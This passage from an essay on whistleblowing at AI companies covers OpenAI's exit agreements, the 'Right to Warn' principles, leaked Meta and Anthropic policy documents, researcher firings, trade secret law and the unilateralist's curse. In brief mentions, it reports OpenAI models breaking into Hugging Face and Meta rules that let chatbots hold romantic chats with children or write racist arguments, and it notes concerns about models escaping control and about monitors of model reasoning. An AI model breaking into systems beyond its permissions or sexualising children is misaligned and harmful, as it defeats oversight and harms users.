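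Its legal footing is also less certain than the series of penalties suggests. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out that every company accused under the rule has settled, so no court has decided whether clauses like these impede whistleblowers. The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad". The Foot Locker case was the first under the rule since Paul Atkins became the SEC's chair in 2025, so nearly two years after the complaint against OpenAI, the SEC under Atkins had brought no such case against the company.

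### The right to warn

Between the Vox articles and the complaint, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

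1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will set up an anonymous process for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let them raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
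4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle prohibits almost exactly what OpenAI had just been caught doing, and the company had already conceded most of it. The fourth is much more demanding, because a company that accepted it would be agreeing in advance to tolerate some leaks.

The signatories attached conditions to this principle. They accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going to the public. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public", so an employee at a company with no such process need not try anything else first. However, the quoted passage refers to "concerns", while the principle refers to confidential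 information. A cautious lawyer could therefore read the passage as allowing employees to voice concerns publicly but not to release confidential documents.

The principle also does not define when a process has failed. Suppose an employee reports the skipped safety test, and the board investigates and concludes in good faith that an equivalent test made up for it, but the employee still thinks the model is dangerous. The process worked if failure means that the company did not listen, but if failure means that the danger remains, the process has failed whenever the employee is unconvinced, and the duty to try it first does little more than delay disclosure. The first definition seems better, but someone other than the employee or the board would have to judge whether the company listened. The independent organisation in the second principle could do this if companies gave it enough access.

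The trade secret condition appears only in the third principle. If it does not also apply to the fourth, an employee whose warnings had failed could publish a model's code, provided this was somehow necessary. If it does apply, it might remove much of the permission the fourth principle grants, because a company can claim that almost any useful technical fact has value to its competitors. For example, a rival could learn which methods to avoid from a test result showing that a safeguard fails. A narrower condition that protected technical but not strategic information would allow an employee to publish the memo but not the code, which is probably close to what the signatories wanted.

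### Breaking a promise

Employers share secrets with people who have agreed to keep them. An employee who leaks has accepted the salary and the access and then broken that agreement, and colleagues who spoke freely in front of her may feel that she deceived them too. If employees who worry about safety become known for breaking confidences, managers, including those at other companies, have a reason to keep them out of the meetings where their worries would matter most.

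Kokotajlo took promises seriously in this sense. He could have signed, kept his equity and talked to reporters anonymously. Instead, he refused to make a promise he might later want to break, and he continued to treat the one he had made when he joined as binding. It is harder to say whether Vox's sources betrayed OpenAI's trust. Anyone who had signed the exit agreement had promised not even to mention it.

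They could reply that OpenAI had no right to the promise because it threatened to take something that employees already owned. Those who declined stood to be worse off than if the company had never asked, whereas a departing employee who declines an extra $50,000 to stay quiet is no worse off. Staff had not known when they joined that the release would require lifelong silence, and some had a week to think about it. A promise extracted in this way has little moral force, and breaking it to reveal how the company extracted it seems justified.

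This reply is much weaker against the confidentiality agreements that people sign on joining. AI researchers are in demand and can usually work elsewhere. They don't know which secrets they will learn, but that is true of everyone who agrees to keep secrets. They also can't easily claim to be surprised that some of the secrets concern danger, since OpenAI had said publicly that it would operate as if the risks were existential. They have a better complaint if the company then breaks its published safety commitments. For example, someone who agreed to secrecy because the company had promised to test its models did not agree to conceal that it had stopped testing them.

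Commenters in the LessWrong thread about Kokotajlo disagreed about confidentiality agreements, but most opposed secret non-disparagement agreements. One commenter, who had signed OpenAI's confidentiality agreements at least three times, thought signing them was perfectly reasonable. But he thought a secret promise not to criticise should disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence as a good sign. Keeping technical details private misleads nobody, whereas a former safety researcher who never criticises OpenAI, and cannot say why, may lead the public to think she has no complaints.

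A second reply to the argument from promises is that no promise can oblige someone to hide a grave danger. Even professions that depend on confidentiality accept a version of this. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, despite the duty of confidentiality.

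The therapist knew whom the patient had threatened and roughly what he planned. An AI researcher usually has a test result and a theory about where it might lead, and equally able colleagues may interpret the result differently. A promise of confidentiality matters more when the danger is less certain, but it still matters when the danger is real. Warning the victim doesn't entitle a therapist to publish the patient's file, and an employee who must reveal a skipped test must still keep the company's other information confidential.

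The exit papers showed that people who might know of a danger had a strong financial reason not to speak, but the papers did not describe any danger. The danger reply therefore supports the Vox leak only indirectly, and the main argument for the leak is about how OpenAI obtained the promises.

The remaining reply is that the people at risk never agreed to anything. If an engineer and a construction company agree to hide a crack in a bridge, the drivers still have a claim to know about it. This seems right, and it explains why an agreement between employer and employee cannot settle the matter. It doesn't show that the engineer should go to a newspaper, because a bridge inspector could close the bridge sooner. In 2024, however, the United States had no such inspector for AI, and the SEC, where an employee could have sent a report, exists to protect investors.

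Some leaks are also harder to justify because the people they put at risk never consented. The public never agreed to let an employee release model weights that criminals could use, and customers never agreed to have their data published along with a memo. An employee who appeals to the interests of third parties has to consider all of them, including those the leak might hurt.

A company could avoid much of this conflict by writing the fourth principle into its contracts. An employee who published the necessary part of a memo after an internal process had failed would then not be breaking her word, because the company would have agreed to the exception when it hired her. Managers would also have less reason to exclude safety-minded staff, since they would know in advance when those staff might speak out. At a company that refuses the principle, employees are still bound by the original promise,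 and each has to judge alone whether the danger is grave enough to break it.

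## Leaked policy papers from Meta and Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

Other leaks went beyond OpenAI's exit papers and exposed what companies had written about their products and the rules they wanted. The best known came from Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Two others, one from Meta and one from Anthropic, dealt directly with AI.

### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

Frances Haugen was a product manager on a Facebook team that worked on political misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, much of which a large part of the staff could access. The pages included research on how the company's Instagram app affected teenagers, descriptions of a programme that spared celebrities and politicians the usual enforcement of Facebook's rules, and employees' warnings that human traffickers were using the platform.

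Haugen used both an official channel and the press. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, comparing internal documents with the company's public statements and arguing that it had misled investors. She also gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them on 13 September 2021. Congress received copies in which her lawyers had blacked out personal details such as the names of junior employees, and more than a dozen news organisations later worked from those copies.

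The complaints gave her some legal protection, because federal law forbids employers from punishing people for reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. It was much less clear whether that protection covered what she gave the newspaper, and Facebook never tested this in court because it did not sue her. But to complain to the SEC, she had to present harm to teenagers as fraud against shareholders. The SEC is not publicly known to have penalized the company as a result.

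According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on eleven of the twelve issues in the study, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The company published the slides with its own notes. Its objection to the headline figure was fair, but readers could judge it only because the leak had pushed Facebook to release the research. On 27 September, two weeks after the series began, Facebook paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13.

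The legal consequences took far longer. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports about Facebook's research. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement* recounts that the states sued in 2023. The case reached trial in August 2026, and Meta settled in the second week without admitting wrongdoing. According to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and accept an independent auditor who can talk to the attorneys general. The Senate passed a children's online safety bill in 2024, but the House let it lapse.

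Haugen deserves only part of the credit for the settlement. In May 2021, four months before the first article, forty-four attorneys general had asked Facebook to drop the children's Instagram. Much of the important evidence at the trial came from other sources. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* also mentions an internal document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature Meta had promoted as a safeguard. The leak probably gave the states a reason to investigate when they did and some idea of what to look for. Most of the remaining credit belongs to their power to demand documents and question executives under oath.

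### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who had broken the Facebook story, later moved to Reuters. On 14 August 2025 he published two articles on Meta's chatbots, which he discussed with Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*. One article drew on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the bots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

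Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which republishes the Reuters text, quotes a rule that allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules also let bots comment on a child's attractiveness, and one approved example concerned an eight-year-old, but they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Bots were also allowed to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false stories about living people if they included a disclaimer that the stories were untrue.

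Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman told Reuters that the passages on children were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that the company had removed them. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that it had not revised the rules until the report made them public, but Meta said it removed the passages in the days after Reuters sent its questions, before the article came out. If so, the prospect of publication was enough to prompt the change. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old text.

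Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version of the standards by 19 September, along with records of who had approved them and who had decided to change them. He could make such a specific request because the leak had revealed the document's title. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The FTC (2025) used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and its announcement did not mention the leaked rules.

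Meta then changed the product. The Decoder (2025) reported that a spokeswoman conceded the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and announced "interim changes" to stop the bots discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 Meta said it would temporarily cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built new ones with parental controls. By October parents could see which topics their children raised with the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

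The leak almost certainly caused the deletions, since Meta had kept the passages until a reporter asked about them. Its part in the later changes is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's bots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Markey had urged the company in 2023 to keep its chatbots away from them. California's legislature was already passing a chatbot safety bill when the FTC acted, as Lennett noted at the time. LatestLY's *Meta To Temporarily Pause AI Character Access for Teens* gives Meta's own reasons for the January pause, which were feedback from parents and a wish to avoid building the same controls twice. Meta was also about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety. The document added proof that the behaviour was partly a matter of policy, when Meta could until then have passed it off as a malfunction.

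### Anthropic's draft bill

Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic publicly urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and many people who work on AI safety thought what it offered in return was far from rigorous.

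Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model by showing that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators would not need a licence, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law.

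Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He suggested a respectable motive for keeping the shutdown power weak, since a president hostile to one company could abuse a strong one. That worry had some basis, because Washington had forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes.

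Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered on 18 October. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He also thought it was probably time to revisit the thresholds, which came from California law, but he defended making the government prove its case in court. In his full statement, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he explained that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like in law.

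The best argument against this leak is that people who negotiate laws need to float compromises without defending each one in public, and a company that expects its drafts to leak may talk to legislators by phone instead. But the offices could have judged the draft better with outside criticism, and Bullock found several plain drafting mistakes within days. The leak also informed Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that he had published quickly partly so that they could start asking questions. The harm looks small, since the draft contained no customer data and nothing that would help a rival build a model. Whoever leaked it may have worked in Congress rather than at Anthropic, and if so may never have promised the company anything.

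Cimino's promise was plainly a response to the leak, but it may not have changed the law Congress is likely to pass. By 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, wanted to let states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is close to what Anthropic's critics had asked for, but Democrats were about to take control of the House, which explains the shift at least as well.

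### Quick promises and slow enforcement

| Change | Time after publication | Who made it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pauses Instagram for children | 2 weeks | Facebook | Meta introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024 instead |
| Limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, with an auditor | Almost 5 years | State attorneys general, through a court settlement | Binding for 5 or 10 years, depending on the term |
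| Meta deletes chatbot rules on romance with children | Before publication | Meta | Unknown, since Meta kept the new rules private |
| Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters | 5 months | Meta | Meta called it temporary |
| Anthropic promises to rewrite its bill | 2 days | Anthropic | Promise only |

The quick changes, such as deleting a paragraph or promising a new draft, all took little effort, and the company could make them alone and later undo them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from 5 November, still described the draft with its original thresholds. Only the settlement let outsiders check and enforce what the company had agreed to, but its daily limit and overnight block last just five years unless other platforms adopt them, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul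 and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

Someone who leaks because she expects a catastrophe within two years can hope for a fast voluntary concession, but the kind of enforcement that followed Haugen's leak would probably come too late.

### Would staff stop writing things down?

Under the argument from accountability, people should be allowed to see the rules a company applies to them. Governments publish their laws for a similar reason, since people cannot object to rules they cannot read. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) made a practical version of this argument about Meta's standards. He understood why the document was confidential, but thought such documents were among the best available guides to how a chatbot will behave. A parent could have tested the bot for weeks without learning which of its answers Meta had approved.

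This argument fits the chatbot rules very well. It also fits the draft bill, which would have set rules for other companies and taken powers away from states. It fits Haugen's documents less well, because most of them were research findings and arguments among staff. Publishing those needs a different justification, which is that Facebook's own researchers had given it reason to doubt what it was telling the public.

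The usual objection is that staff who expect leaks stop writing candid assessments. An engineer who would have written "this model is not safe to release" instead writes "some questions remain open", or raises the matter only in conversation. Her managers then know less, and so does any regulator or outside evaluator who later reads the files. With AI, this could be worse than the secrecy the leak was meant to end, because outsiders depend heavily on what insiders record.

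The most direct evidence comes from Meta. In October 2021, weeks after Haugen's first disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussion groups on safety. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. The documents indicated that after Haugen's leak Meta's lawyers had advised researchers on sensitive topics either to describe their findings more vaguely or to involve a lawyer so that their communications might be privileged. Meta replied that the employees had used a few examples to build a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. A month later a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that privilege did not protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers.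 The judge in the states' case also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

This is fairly good evidence that candour suffered at Meta, but weaker evidence that leaks were the cause. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over the same documents, and the suits against Meta multiplied in the same years. The advice also came from lawyers, whereas the objection is that researchers will censor themselves. And Facebook had suppressed awkward findings before anyone leaked them. According to a court filing made public in November 2025, it dropped a study in 2020 after early results suggested that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said it dropped the study because the method was flawed.

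Better measurements of how disclosure affects internal discussion come from outside the technology industry. The Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates had long recorded its meetings, though most members did not realise that the transcripts survived. In 1993 the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after the change. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the transcripts and found that less experienced members brought more data to meetings but took less part in the back-and-forth. They judged that the better preparation probably outweighed the lost spontaneity. Disclosure therefore had mixed effects, and publication on a known schedule is much easier to prepare for than a leak.

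The objection therefore has more force against leaking assessments than against leaking rules. Meta could not have had contractors train a chatbot to its standards without writing the standards down, however much it feared a leak, but researchers can do their work without writing frank memos. Someone deciding whether to leak a frank memo should consider that colleagues may write fewer of them afterwards. That loss is easiest to justify when the memo shows that the company has misled the public, as the memo about the skipped safety test would. Blacking out the names of junior staff, as Haugen's lawyers did, should make colleagues less afraid of being quoted next, but it doesn't reduce a company's fear of being sued.

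Leaks from systems designed to collect frank admissions would be the hardest to defend on this ground. American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and regulators generally do not use those reports to punish honest errors. If an AI company ran a similar programme, publishing one engineer's report might expose one danger but stop engineers from reporting dozens of others.

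## Researchers dismissed for sharing documents with outsiders

Facebook never sued Frances Haugen, although she gave tens of thousands of pages to Congress and the press. Researchers at OpenAI and Google have lost their jobs over disclosures that, according to their employers, went to a few private recipients. The companies have published very little evidence, so outsiders mostly have to weigh the researchers' accounts against the companies' short statements.

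### Aschenbrenner's two documents

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team trying to keep highly capable AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, had also spent time on safety. The report did not establish what either man had leaked, and little more has become public about Izmailov.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had spent a day writing a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he shared it from his work account with three outside researchers for comment, which he says was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential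 in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He thought the date was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for controlling such systems.

If his description is accurate, the document revealed nothing about how to build a model. The remark about preparedness may have been more awkward for OpenAI than the date, since a reader could take it to mean that the company expected AGI within a few years and had no schedule for preparing.

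The other document, which never left the company, was a memo in which Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or key methods. He sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident. He says that human resources gave him a formal warning for this, and that the company later told him the warning was why he faced "a firing and not a warning" over the planning document. Writing to the board, whose job is to supervise management, is internal reporting, the mildest of the five kinds of disclosure.

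OpenAI denies that it fired Aschenbrenner for raising security concerns. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024). The article also revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI. That makes Aschenbrenner's worry about security look reasonable, though it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him. He also said that the company had accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document.

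He has given the only detailed account, and he has an obvious interest in it. But he told Patel that he had turned down close to $1 million in equity because he would not sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and refusing to sign left him free to give that account.

### Margaret Mitchell's files

In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in a case involving much more material. Mitchell had led the company's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who left in late 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, but the company insisted she had resigned.

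A source told Axios that Mitchell then used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru (*Scoop*, 2021). Google locked her account in January, saying that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts. It did not say whose they were. Google fired her a month later, citing confidential business documents and "private data of other employees" in a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that her union had worried from the start that Google was retaliating for her activism and her support of Gebru.

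Looking for evidence of discrimination is a respectable aim, and an employee who expects the company to investigate itself badly has a reason to keep copies. Taking thousands of files is much harder to defend. As in the Cafasso case, the amount someone takes affects whether the purpose can excuse it, and colleagues whose private data was taken had no say. The number comes from Google, though, and an automated alarm does not distinguish between files a person chose and files a script collected.

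### Three more dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and no news organisation has shown that they did.

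Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, while METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had been promoting a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning from the people monitoring it. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with the outside researcher and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says the company gave her a reason unrelated to outsiders.

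According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. It may have good reasons for that, including the researchers' privacy, but a company with a weak case would also benefit from withholding the details. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that telling Aschenbrenner exactly why he was fired had made OpenAI look worse.

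Aschenbrenner believed custom allowed him to share his document, and Balesni believed the company had given him permission. Both say they removed what was sensitive. Neither precaution protects an employee if the employer decides afterwards what was allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but careful people would react that way if they couldn't tell what the rule was.

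Most American employees work at will, which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. None of these companies had to prove that the documents were valuable, or even secret. They would have to prove both to win a trade secret case.

### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any business or technical information, including plans, methods and code, can be a trade secret under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The owner must protect it, and it must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Facts that an employee has memorised may also qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, so an employee who takes no documents could still disclose a trade secret.

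Unreleased model weights easily meet the definition if the company guards them. The memo about the skipped safety test probably does not. Keeping it secret spares the company embarrassment, but the statute requires that someone else could profit from the information. A rival might profit from the results of a failed test, but probably not from an admission that nobody ran one. The line in Aschenbrenner's document about 2027 or 2028 would also be unlikely to qualify if OpenAI had already published a similar date.

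Someone who acquires a trade secret under a duty of secrecy, such as an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement, misappropriates it by disclosing it without the owner's consent. So does someone who discloses it knowing that it came through a person who owed the owner that duty, such as a reporter who knows about the agreement. Working the secret out independently, or by taking apart a product bought in a shop, is lawful.

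*18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* lets the owner of a trade secret sue for its own losses and for the defendant's gains. A court can instead order the defendant to pay a reasonable royalty for disclosing the secret. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the damages, so a loss of $10 million could cost the defendant $30 million plus the owner's legal fees. An employee who leaked a memo from conscience could argue that she acted without malice. But even the basic damages for leaking a leading model's weights would be far more than an employee could pay.

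### Theft and espionage

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage, in which the defendant knows or intends that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agent, carries up to fifteen years.

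The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the kind these laws were written for. He copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies and founding one of his own. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

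Aschenbrenner says he sent a document to three people for feedback, while Ding was building a business. The economic-benefit requirement distinguishes the two cases fairly well. It would also help an employee who gave a newspaper the memo about the skipped test, because she would not be trying to enrich anyone.

It would help much less if she posted the model's weights. She might want only to expose a danger, but she would know that rival companies and foreign governments could download the file within hours. The espionage offence does not require her to want that result, and a prosecutor could argue that her knowledge was enough. Her defence would then depend on the jury accepting that foreseeing a benefit is different from conferring one.

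### An immunity that stops short of the press

Congress created the federal right to sue over trade secrets in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and included an immunity for some disclosures. It protects an individual from liability under any federal or state trade secret law, civil or criminal. Under the United States Code, the disclosure must meet all of these conditions:

- The person makes it in confidence.
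- The recipient is an attorney or a federal, state or local official.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers disclosing a trade secret in a court filing, provided the person files it under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees. If an employee's contract omits it, the employer can still sue that employee for its losses but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees.

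According to Grimes, in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, the first court to grant the immunity did so for a dismissed manager who had kept company secrets and given some of them to her lawyer. Her former employer's claim over that disclosure failed. But an employee may have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's claim at the outset. The court refused because nothing yet showed what he meant to do with the documents.

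The immunity would not cover any of the disclosures that OpenAI complained about, because the three outside researchers and METR are not officials or lawyers. A newspaper would not qualify either. The immunity also doesn't cover contract claims, so an employer can still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, subject to the public policy defence.

The requirement to suspect a violation of law is as much of an obstacle for AI researchers here as it is under the SEC's rule. If an employee shows an official a design that she thinks could escape human control, but she doesn't suspect that any law has been broken, the immunity does not apply, even though the official may be the right person to tell.

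In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal calls for the law to rely more on insiders. She points out that courts have refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of programs that helped convict them. When legislators are slow to require openness and companies can claim trade secrecy, she argues, protecting whistleblowers is one of the few remaining ways to find out what a system does. Her main concern is discrimination, which is often already illegal, so the 2016 immunity suits her cases better than those of researchers who fear a catastrophe.

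### The publisher's position

The person who publishes a trade secret is in a stronger legal position than the person who supplied it, at least before publication. *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999) concerned Robert Lane, a student who ran a website about Ford cars. Anonymous sources sent him internal Ford documents, including material on engine problems and fuel economy, and he put some of them online. Ford asked a federal court in Michigan to stop him.

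The judge found that Lane had probably violated Michigan's trade secret law. She still refused to forbid him from publishing, because that would have been a prior restraint, a court order blocking speech in advance. The First Amendment allows such orders only in exceptional circumstances, and commercial harm to Ford did not qualify. Her decision left Ford free to seek damages after publication and did not protect Lane's sources.

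The ruling does not bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and the California Supreme Court has given publishers less protection. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), a man had posted a program that could unlock encrypted DVDs. The court held that a judge could order him to take it down without violating the First Amendment if the program really contained a trade secret. It reasoned that the technical details added little to public debate. A California judge who followed that reasoning might well stop a website from posting a model's code, but would find it much harder to stop a newspaper from printing the memo about the skipped test.

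### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that would remain even if the law protected any employee who leaked with good intentions. When several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, the person most likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its value. The group therefore acts too often, even if every member is sensible and sincere. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

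Suppose 100 insiders have access to a file whose publication would do more harm than good, and each has a 2% chance of misjudging this and leaking it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten insiders, it would be about 18%.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the researchers' mistakes are independent. Colleagues read the same documents and discuss them with each other, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If they coincided perfectly, either all 100 would misjudge the leak or none would, and the chance of a harmful leak would fall to 2%. The real figure lies between 2% and the estimate that assumes independence.

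Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position pool their evidence and reasons if they can. If they can't, each should consider what the others' inaction implies, or defer to a rule or to what most of the group would decide. For example, an engineer alarmed by the file should ask why 99 colleagues with the same access have not shared it.

Unanimous silence is also an unreliable guide, however. Several hundred people worked at the blood-testing company Theranos, but only a handful told regulators or the Wall Street Journal that its tests were unreliable. The others' silence was poor evidence that speaking would be wrong, because many had never seen the test results and some feared the company's lawyers. Silence is even harder to interpret at an AI company that has just fired three researchers over contact with outsiders. And if all 100 insiders wait for someone else to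 speak first, none of them will speak.

A rule requiring several people to agree before a leak would be a compromise. The table below uses the harmful leak just described. For the beneficial leak, each insider has a 5% chance of both seeing that it is justified and being willing to act. That chance is low because leaking would probably end the insider's career.

| Insiders who must agree | Chance of the harmful leak | Chance of the beneficial leak |
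|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 96% |
| 5 | 5% | 56% |
| All 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

Requiring five people to sign off nearly eliminates the harmful leak but also blocks the beneficial one almost half the time. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the file. A mistaken leak of model weights can't be undone, so a demanding rule makes sense even if it sometimes blocks a useful disclosure. Leaking the memo about the skipped test can do much less damage, and waiting for a fifth signature might do more harm than the leak.

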